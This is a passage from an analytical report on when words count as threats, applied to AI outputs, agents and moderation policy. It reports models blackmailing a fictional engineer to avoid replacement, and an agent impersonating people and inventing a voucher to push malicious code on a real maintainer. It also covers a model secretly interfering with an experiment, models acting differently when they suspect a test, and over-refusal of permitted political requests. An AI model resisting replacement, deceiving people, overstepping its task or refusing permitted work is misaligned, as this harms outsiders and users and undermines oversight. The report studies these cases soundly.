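Calvert (2026), in *Numbers, Seashells, and Social Media*, sorts Moss's reasoning into the usual meaning of the numbers, the meaning the group intended, the immediate setting of the flag, and the political climate. Moss gave the climate little weight because it was the same for everybody. The Rushdie example shows that climate should count for more when earlier violence is connected to the particular phrase or target. Apart from intention, five questions largely decide these cases.

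1. What does the symbol or slogan usually mean to the people who will see it?
2. Who is the target? Protesters routinely denounce a president, but few people have a political reason to denounce the man next door.
3. Where does it appear? Jubilee's lawn made the cross more menacing, and the impeachment signs made the flag less so.
4. Who is the audience? A crowd of supporters may hear a slogan that the target would hear as a warning.
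5. Is there any sign of a plan, such as a date, an address, a weapon or a demand?

No single answer to these questions settles whether a statement is a real threat. Someone can make a real threat against a president or at a rally. A threat can be real without a violent symbol, for example if it gives a date and a home address. The questions also help separate threats from speech that is merely hateful, since Black's cross expressed a vile ideology whether or not he was threatening anybody.

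Suppose a user asks a language model for slogans to carry at a march against a governor. "86 the governor" is easy to interpret, because it usually means removing the governor from office, which voters or legislators can do. Virginia's state motto, "Sic semper tyrannis" ("thus always to tyrants"), is more violent. The state seal shows a defeated tyrant lying on the ground, and John Wilkes Booth is said to have shouted the motto after shooting Abraham Lincoln. The motto would still look like a political quotation on a placard at a march, but it would look much less like one in an unsigned letter to the governor's home.

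The user who wants "I know where you live, and I will hurt you on Friday" on his sign has a weaker case. He may mean Friday's election, but a politician looking out of her office window sees a stranger who claims to know her address. "We'll hurt you at the polls on Friday" keeps his joke and removes most of what would frighten her. If he insists on mentioning her address, it is fair to wonder why the joke needs it.

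Burning effigies is also a traditional form of protest. As Comey's lawyers recount, Americans burned so many effigies of John Jay over a treaty with Britain in the 1790s that he reportedly said he could have crossed the country by their light. A cartoon of a papier-mâché governor on a bonfire in the town square belongs to that tradition. A drawing of a black school principal hanging from a noose outside her own recognizable house falls outside it, because the noose, like the burning cross, has a history of racial terror, and the house suggests that someone has been there.

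Most of this can be found in the request, including the usual meaning of the symbol, the target and any details that suggest a plan. But the model usually has no information about where the picture will end up or who will look at it. The user may post the same picture of the governor's effigy to a protest group or tape it to the governor's front door. A model can therefore have good reason to draw the bonfire for a user who mentions the march and to refuse one who asks for a picture sized to fit the governor's door.

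## Does it matter whether a model that can act means what it threatens?

When the Bing chatbot promised in 2023 to report Marvin von Hagen to the authorities, it had no means of contacting them. Developers now connect models to email accounts, web browsers and users' files, so a chatbot may be able to carry out such a promise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) mentions a case in which a version of Claude, a family of models from Anthropic, used a police tip form during a test to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide.

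### Can it, and would it?

Suppose a man gets a message from an AI agent: "Pay this $100 invoice by Friday or I'll delete your photos." He doesn't owe the money, but losing the photos would be as bad for him as losing $1,000. Let *c* be the probability that the agent can delete them, and *w* the probability that it will do so if it can and he refuses. Refusing costs him 1,000*cw* dollars on average. If he trusts the agent to leave the photos alone once he pays, paying is cheaper whenever *cw* is above 0.1.

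If he thinks there is only a 5% chance that the agent can reach the photos, he should refuse, even if it seems certain to try. If he gave the agent permission to delete files last month, *c* is 1, and he has reason to pay if the chance that it will act is over 10%. Schiller's pizza example needed only one probability because Biggs could see that Wedge was able to punch him.

The sender's sincerity affects this calculation only through *w*. People are more likely to carry out sincere threats than bluffs, so the target of a human threat tries to guess whether it is sincere. Researchers can estimate *w* for a model by putting it in the same situation many times and counting how often it carries out the threat, without first settling whether it has intentions.

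An agent with an email account can publish a secret or complain to someone's employer, but it can't physically hurt anyone unless it also controls a machine or gets a person to do it. The threats it can most easily carry out therefore fall outside the legal definition of a true threat, which covers only violence. But a woman who receives "I will hurt you on Friday" from an agent still has reason to be afraid, because she doesn't know whether the sender could physically reach her.

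### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025 Anthropic tested what models would do with damaging information about someone who was about to replace them. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the company's description of an early version of the test, in which Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

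Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates between 65% and 96% for leading models in the scenarios that put them under the most pressure. The company, emails and affair in the scenarios were invented. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* says the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to reach their goals, and that models preferred ethical options when they had them. The rates therefore describe models without such options. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use.

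In one variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If the model had been performing for the researchers, one would expect it to blackmail more often when it wrote that it was being tested. But the researchers did not assign runs to the two groups, so the comparison can't prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. The same details in a run might have led the model both to write that it was being tested and to refrain from blackmail.

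Blackmail is legally a form of extortion, not a true threat. Telling people about an affair may be lawful, but using the prospect of telling them to get something is wrong. The message still meets all of speech act theory's conditions for a threat, and the only reason nobody was threatened in these experiments is that the engineer was fictional.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also found failures in other scenarios. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to run an experiment it had already objected to. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they warn against using the figures to rank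 models. But their results suggest that a good score on the blackmail test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different conflict.

They also describe a real case of coercion. An autonomous agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. One of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The harm came first, and any threat lay in the possibility of more harm to follow.

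### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models in hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began acting against people outside the exercises. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off.

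The instructions for that run mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and then decided that it could reach its target through the project. It wrote to the maintainers, posing as a human user. When an outside developer warned them that the code was malicious, the model invented a second person to vouch for it. The maintainers never accepted the code. Bot Mutiny reports that the model was still pressing the maintainers when the run ended, and that the run ended only because the model had used up its text allowance. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

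None of these accounts describes a threat. Mythos 5 needed the maintainers to stay unaware of the harm, whereas a threat works only if its target knows about the harm. But in the incident a model did put pressure on real people, which raised the question a court would ask about a human defendant, whether it understood what it was doing. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

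To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the run without internet access. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers stopped the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then edited the model's summary to add up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

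With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly with only about four in place, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, but it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Timing probably explains most of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's replays and AISI's, which started when the malicious code was ready to send. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early in the run, but in only 13% after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that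 the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

### What could stand in for intent?

A jury infers what a defendant meant from what he wrote, how he behaved at other times and what he did next. Investigators can collect similar evidence about a model, and they can also rerun the event and examine the model's internal computations, which no court can do with a defendant.

The obvious place to start is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three other exercises in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It said the models seemed to have believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces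 of the evidence, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. During the exercise, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which in a person would be close to an admission of recklessness.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same slant in the maintainer's case. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that he was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every bad argument they found favored the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect motivated reasoning, because confusion alone should sometimes lead to errors in the other direction.

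A model's stated reasoning is more convincing when it counts against the model, much as a court gives more weight to a confession than to an excuse. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its conduct was therefore consistent with its reasoning, and its mistake seems to have been about whether it had permission. But in many cases there is no relevant reasoning to weigh. Across the models in AISI's replays, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harming real people, and the rest look more like negligence.

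Consistency between settings is harder to fake with a few sentences. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would cause real harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. In a person, such a gap would suggest that they knew and didn't care. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may work better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks. If so, a correct answer in an interview may reveal little about what guided the model while it was working.

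A pattern of behavior across many situations can still help predict what a model will do. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

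The most direct evidence of whether a model means a threat is what it does when it has the means to carry it out. Researchers could have the fictional engineer refuse the model's demand and see whether it sends the emails about his affair. If it does, it has shown more than an ability to write threats. If it doesn't, it may have been bluffing, or it may have had no further use for the threat. Kissine gave the second explanation for why people don't carry out their threats.

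The reason a model stops also matters. In the 100 exercises, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles for not completing an attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might well act if the obstacles disappeared. A single act of restraint is even weaker evidence of a decent motive. One of Anthropic's internal research models broke into other people's systems and stopped as soon as it realized that they were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually kept attacking.

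Internal measurements could in principle avoid relying on what models write, which is unreliable. Researchers record patterns of activity inside a model and try to work out what they represent. Anthropic found weak signs that some of Mythos 5's statements during its exercise were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. That supports the suspicion of biased reasoning but falls far short of detecting a wish to hurt someone. A model could accurately represent a person as real and still have nothing that should be called malice.

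### When the model suspects a test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly detect them, which can make the results overstate or understate the danger. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it wouldn't do to a real person, so the test exaggerates the risk. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

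If a model instead suspects that researchers are checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of the 100-exercise runs. Newer Claude models mentioned it much more often and attacked much less. Newer models also began the attack in only 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognized a test. Both explanations could be true, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

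Suspicion can distort interviews too. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that its actions might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Suspicion can also distort follow-through, because a model that recognizes the engineer as fictional has no real affair to expose. Internal measurements depend less on what a model writes, but researchers have to take them while the model is acting, and how it acts may depend on whether it has noticed the test.

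A model's remark that it is in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where models were doing ordinary work. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation isn't real.

### "It was only playing a role"

A developer might reply that the model was just playing a part, as Murray Shanahan and his co-authors say chatbots do. Many stories feature machines that resist being switched off, so a model in the blackmail scenario may have continued a familiar story. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas", as if somebody had written them for the exercise.

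If that explanation is right, it matters to the developers who have to fix the model. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and goes ahead. Developers might change the stories and examples a model learns from if it imitates vengeful machines, but they would do better to look at what the training rewards if it misreads evidence to finish a task. Anthropic found that adding training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

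The defence doesn't help the maintainer, who was not taking part in any fiction with the model. He had received messages about his own project that seemed to come from other programmers. The author of the anonymous letter in *Elonis* might escape conviction because he had misjudged his reader, and imprisoning someone for a misunderstanding would be harsh. Mythos 5 does not face prison, so any mistake it made matters mainly as a clue to what it will do next time.

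If a real engineer received the blackmail message and learned that the model was only playing a character, he would still need to know whether it had his wife's email address.

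## Which test should a harm policy for model outputs use?

A court decides whether words were a threat after someone has said or sent them, but a developer's harm policy has to cover words that the user hasn't yet sent or the model hasn't yet written. The policy can borrow ideas from the law, but a model can't call witnesses or wait to see how the target reacts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

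OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers threats under broader rules. A model should not be gratuitously abusive towards individuals, although it may make fun of a balding professor who requests it. It should refuse to help with illegal conduct, and it may write gory scenes where they suit an artistic, historical or news context. Separate usage policies apply to the people who use the models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company may prohibit using its services for threats, intimidation and harassment under these policies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes concerning threats in an August update to the Model Spec.

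The Model Spec gives a lot of weight to the purpose users reveal. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, the model should answer, because the question is only geometry. It should refuse if he reveals that he wants the figure to work out how much explosive to buy, since helping him would implicitly endorse his plan. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume the user means well. It must not decide whether to help by questioning the user about his intent.

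That last rule makes sense for threats because a man who wants to frighten his former partner can lie and say he is writing a novel. The question would therefore mostly inconvenience real novelists.

The Model Spec also lets a model translate, summarize or correct text the user supplies, even if the model would not normally produce such content. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little that is dangerous from a new version of it. That reasoning works well for a summary of a stranger's threatening email but less well for a man who wants the grammar corrected in his own threatening letter, because the danger depends on who will read the letter next. The exception doesn't override the rule against helping with illegal conduct, so the model should presumably still refuse him.

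*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and priorities Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. In a sincere assertion, the speaker claims in their own voice that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know doesn't directly express the speaker's views, such as a line in a role-play. Claude's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions.

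Anthropic uses "sincere" and "performative" differently from speech act theorists. For Searle, a liar's assertion is insincere because he lacks the belief he expresses. In Anthropic's sense, the same lie is a sincere assertion because the liar presents it as his own view. Austin's performative utterances, such as "I promise", are normally things people say in earnest, whereas Anthropic uses "performative" for things people don't say in earnest. If one extends Anthropic's distinction to threats, a bluff counts as sincere and a villain's line as performative. Although the vocabulary is confusing, the law and speech act theory also distinguish the two cases in this way.

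Performative speech can still do harm, as when a user plans to leave lines Claude wrote for a villain on his neighbor's windshield. The honesty rules don't cover that harm, so Claude has to weigh it against the value of the work. The factors Anthropic lists include how likely and severe the harm is, whether the user could easily get the same thing elsewhere, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only help someone who does. Anthropic values fiction about dark subjects but warns that some people use creative work "as a shield". It also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

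Both companies therefore rely mainly on a model's judgment in context, and neither uses the legal definition of a true threat as its test. This approach can allow threats in a crime novel, but it also makes refusals hard for users to predict.

### How Ofcom turns a crime into a moderation rule

Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) explains how a moderator can apply the "reasonable grounds to infer" standard in Britain's Online Safety Act. The standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and removing a post has no criminal consequences for its author.

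For threats, Ofcom tells platforms to start with the broadest offence, which comes from a 2010 Scottish law. A post can count under that law even if everyone involved is in England. The moderator follows these steps.

1. Is the behavior threatening, given the conversation around it, the customs of the platform and any friendship between the people involved?
2. Would it be likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm? Nobody has to have been afraid. A threat that someone could realistically carry out is more likely to qualify, and so is one that targets a person for a characteristic such as race or disability.
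3. If so, the moderator may infer that the poster had the required state of mind.
4. Was the behavior reasonable in the circumstances? Threatening to sue over an unpaid debt usually is.

The third step makes a partly subjective test nearly an objective-listener standard, because the moderator infers the poster's state of mind from the reader's fear. Scottish law makes this easier, since a person there can be reckless without having thought about the risk. If Mark had publicly posted "Enjoy your walk home tonight" to Julie without realizing that she would be frightened, a platform could have to remove the post, even though an American court could not convict him.

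Ofcom keeps more of the mental element for posts likely to cause only harassment or distress. The moderator needs grounds to infer that the poster knew his behavior might be threatening. Obviously menacing words are good grounds if they were posted in a place with a wide audience, but weaker grounds in a forum where everyone posts that sort of thing.

An annex to the guidance sets out the threatening communications offence in section 181. A person can commit it with words he did not write, so a user who sends a threat drafted by a model can't defend himself by saying that the model wrote it. Causing a message to be sent counts as sending it, which could cover someone who has an agent send his emails, although he would still need the guilty state of mind. The reader's fear can also be that someone other than the sender will carry out the threat, so Comey's argument that a threat must express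 the speaker's own intention to act would be weaker in Britain.

Ofcom's guidance on quotation is sensible. A post isn't illegal merely because it depicts a crime, and when someone shares another person's threat, the moderator considers the sharer's state of mind. The guidance is less convincing about software, because it describes a bot as a tool that a person has programmed for a "specific or predefined task", which fits an automated weather forecast much better than a chatbot.

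### Why platforms ban more than the law does

A platform can also avoid these judgments by adopting rules that prohibit more than the law does. Ofcom accepts that such a platform can meet its duty to take content down by enforcing those rules properly.

*The Bypass Strategy* (2024), a law article about an earlier draft of the guidance, argues that this gives platforms a strong reason to stop considering intent. Most speech crimes require a guilty state of mind, which software and hurried moderators are bad at detecting. A platform that tries to judge state of mind will make many mistakes, and the regulator may penalize it for them. A broad, simple rule is easier to apply consistently and catches most of the illegal posts.

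The article uses a tweet from January 2010 to show how hard the judgment can be. A man joked about blowing up Robin Hood Airport in England. A court convicted him, and he did not win his case until 2012, but a moderator may have a few seconds to decide whether such a message is a real threat.

The danger is that a platform will remove everything that has the form of a threat, including obvious sarcasm. Such a rule would have caught Watts's remark about the rifle. A government that punished people under it would violate their freedom of speech, and the article argues that the state shouldn't push private companies into enforcing it either. It argues that platforms have too many posts to judge the legality of each one, so it recommends that Ofcom publish template rules that go no further than the Act requires.

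The article also acknowledges that over-removal may not happen, since users complain when platforms delete too much. Meta, for example, has let people post images of human rights abuses to raise awareness but not to promote the abuses. The article warns that rules based on purpose, like this one, have high error rates, which a platform under legal pressure might reduce by dropping the distinction. The current guidance still permits the shortcut, and Ofcom only encourages platforms to think carefully about its effects on expression.

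Refusing every request that contains a threat would keep the stranger's threat out of the email summary. Model developers are similarly tempted to adopt this policy because it would be simple and the public would never see the missing text.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can block harmless language or let a real threat through. Researchers can reduce either error by allowing more of the other, so readers can't judge a filter well from only one of the two error rates.

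Early chatbots often refused harmless requests. XSTest, a set of prompts that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. It also contains 200 unsafe requests for comparison, which a model could handle perfectly by refusing everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe requests. Models that old are now of historical interest, and the test measured how models react to violent words rather than whether they can recognize a threat.

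More recently, models have also refused to write political material, as the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) describes. Some refused briefly, without giving a reason, while others cited law, policy or safety. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, replied that material criticizing governments, especially for protests, could put people at risk or "escalate tension".

An accompanying chart, the Oversight Board's *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Violent Material Prompts Only* (2026), covers requests to satirize or justify violence. Models refused most of these requests whether they concerned a country with permissive or restrictive speech laws, which suggests that the models weren't applying local law. But someone who asks for satire may want to mock the people who threaten a president, while someone who asks for a justification may be looking for encouragement. A combined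 refusal rate doesn't show whether models can distinguish the two, and it leaves out the threats that models wrote when they should have refused.

Even an excellent filter produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million conversations contain a real threat, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will find 990 real threats and flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, so roughly one flag in a hundred is correct. These figures are invented, but any company with many users faces this problem. At OpenAI, trained staff review the conversations that automated systems flag, partly because the software may miss intent or nuance.

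### What carries over from the courts

The best reason to borrow the courts' test is that much of it doesn't require a theory of a model's mind. Four of the five contextual factors from *R.D.*, all but the recipient's reaction, can apply before anyone receives the message. The model's conversation with the user may even contain evidence that a court would find valuable, such as earlier drafts and a request to make the message "scarier".

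A model usually lacks information from outside the conversation, such as whether the user will send the message, whether the recipient has blocked him, and what happened between them last week. It also has to answer thousands of requests a minute, while a court has months to consider one case.

Courts require strong proof because they punish people, whereas a policy is meant to prevent harm, and its penalty is often just a refusal. Let *p* be the probability that a requested text will reach a real person as a threat, *H* the harm if it does, and *C* the loss from refusing a harmless request. Refusing is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a delivered threat is 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the model should refuse once *p* passes 5%.

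The same formula shows why a criminal court needs more certainty. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%. A developer that refused requests only when it was that sure would help with many threats. But at a threshold of 5%, a request at the threshold has a 95% chance of being harmless, so the developer needs to be right that its refusals do users little harm.

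The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private developer may refuse to write insults, praise for violence or anything else, even if the user would have a right to publish it. A policy that copied the law of true threats would have allowed Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, which contained no statement that anyone would hurt him.

Over-refusal partly resembles the chilling effect that worried Kagan in *Counterman*, because in both cases a rule aimed at threats also suppresses other speech. But a chilled speaker keeps quiet because he fears prosecution, and a novelist whose chatbot refuses has no such fear. The refusal is more like an illustrator turning down a commission, since she can still write the passage herself or try another model.

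An overcautious rule for model outputs may do a lot of damage in total. An illustrator who is squeamish about violence affects only her own clients, while one developer's rule can affect hundreds of millions of people, many of whom will never learn that the model softened a scene or left a threat out of a summary. Kagan's remedy, proof of a guilty state of mind, doesn't transfer to models, because a model can't prove what its user is thinking. A policy can instead protect honest users by requiring some sign that the words will reach a real target before treating them as a threat.

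### When the user types the threat

The comparison with chilled speech is much closer when a company reports its users to the police. On September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" right away. The next night she allegedly wrote that she had bought a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages and human reviewers then alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). She faces a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she told officers she used Claude like a "diary".

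This account comes from the arrest report, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the case. It was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, according to a Tom's Hardware article linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

It isn't obvious that she threatened anybody. If she believed that only software would read her messages, she was much like someone writing in a notebook. The man in *McRae* at least knew his fellow inmates were listening. Florida's law covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, and Anthropic's reviewers did view these. But since *Counterman* the state must also show that she was aware her words might seem threatening. That would be hard to prove if she expected no human reader, and much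 easier if she knew reviewers might see the conversation.

Anthropic did not need to settle this before contacting police. According to Dellinger, the company's support documents allow it to disclose information if it believes that there is an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm and that disclosure may prevent the harm. OpenAI similarly notifies police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk to others, and it doesn't require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a time. Both tests rightly concern what the user may do, because someone who quietly plans a shooting and threatens no one may be the most dangerous user.

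A mistaken report does far more harm than a mistaken refusal, because it can bring armed officers to the door of someone who was only venting. Under the formula above, a company should be much surer before it calls the police than before it declines to write something. It should also consider that reporting may keep some users from getting help. The Model Spec recommends that a model respond to "I want to shoot someone" by suggesting that the user talk to a trusted person or seek professional help, but people who expect a visit from the police may never type that sentence.

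### A stepwise test

This test for what a model should write or send is this report's own synthesis, and no court or company has adopted it. It starts from how a reasonable reader would understand the words. It also treats the user's purpose as evidence of where the words will end up, without requiring proof of guilt.

1. **Use or mention.** Is the model repeating somebody else's words? If so, it should make clear whose they are and keep the wording accurate. But an assistant that passes on Daniel's threat for Daniel is helping him threaten, however it phrases the email.
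2. **Frame.** Will everybody likely to read the words understand them as fiction, a joke or a slogan? A frame that only the user can see does not protect anyone else.
3. **Target.** Do the words point to a real person or group? A name alone may not be enough, but a name together with a street, a routine or a current quarrel usually is.
4. **Delivery.** Are the words likely to reach the target, or someone who would pass them on? For an agent, this is simply the address line.
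5. **Means.** Could the sender carry out the threat, or would the target reasonably think so? Real means make the situation more urgent. A lack of means doesn't make the words acceptable, because a bluff also frightens people.
6. **Evident purpose.** What does the conversation show about what the user wants? The model should go by what he has said and asked for, without interrogating him or inventing a motive.

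The model can normally go ahead if there is a clear attribution or a shared frame, such as fiction, unless the user's evident purpose undermines it, as when he says that the "story" will go on his neighbor's windshield. Without either, the model has enough reason to refuse or change the wording if the target is real and the threat is likely to be delivered, even if it isn't sure that the user is malicious.

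The table applies this test and the two legal standards to "I know where you live, and I will hurt you on Friday". In the subjective column, the minimum is recklessness, as in *Counterman*.

| Setting | Subjective-intent standard | Objective-listener standard | Stepwise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain in a crime story | No threat. The user means to tell a story. | No threat. Readers know it is fiction. | Write it. |
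| Jealous companion character | Probably no threat, because no person chose the words or knowingly took the risk. | No threat while the user is playing along. Possibly one if she has stopped or the character uses her real address. | Continue only while she shares the game. Leave out her real address unless she put it into the story. |
| Summary of a stranger's email | The assistant's user has threatened no one. The stranger may have. | The stranger's email is a threat. A clearly attributed summary is not. | Keep the threat, quote it exactly and name the sender. |
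| Draft to a former partner | A threat once the user sends it, if he saw the risk that it would frighten her. | A threat once he sends it. | Refuse, and offer a firm message without the threat. |
| Sign for a march | Depends on whether the user realized that the politician might feel threatened. | Uncertain. The march and the election help him, but the claim to know her address does not. | Suggest "We'll hurt you at the polls on Friday". |
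| Email from an AI agent | Probably no guilty person, unless someone asked for intimidation or knowingly ran the risk. | A threat. | Don't send it, and tell the user why. |

The subjective standard is the least useful of the three for a harm policy. It would allow the agent's frightening email because nobody meant it as a threat. The objective standard handles that email correctly, but it applies to messages that people have already communicated, so it offers little guidance about a draft that hasn't been sent.

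The stepwise test also fails when a user asks for a speech to "Mr. Hale" without mentioning that Mr. Hale lives next door. If the model detects that the neighbor is real, it can write the scene with another name and another trash day. This change matters very little to a novelist, but it removes the details that would make the speech frightening to the neighbor. A harasser could restore them in a few seconds, but he could also have written the threat himself, so the model's help made little difference. It would make more difference if he wanted the threat in a language he can't write, or a thousand versions for a thousand people, so a policy should be stricter about those requests.

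The steps also require judgment, and two models could give different answers about the sign. To use the test, a company would have to measure both kinds of error in each setting separately, since a model that handles crime fiction well may still summarize threats badly.

The agent's email is one of the easiest of the six settings for a policy to handle, though it is probably the hardest for a criminal court. The agent has the recipient's address and is about to send the words itself, so no guess about delivery is needed.

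The companion case is harder. When the user types "please stop, you're scaring me", the model can briefly drop the character and ask whether she wants to go on. OpenAI's rule against checking a user's motives before agreeing to help doesn't cover this question. If she is enjoying the story, the question briefly interrupts the suspense.
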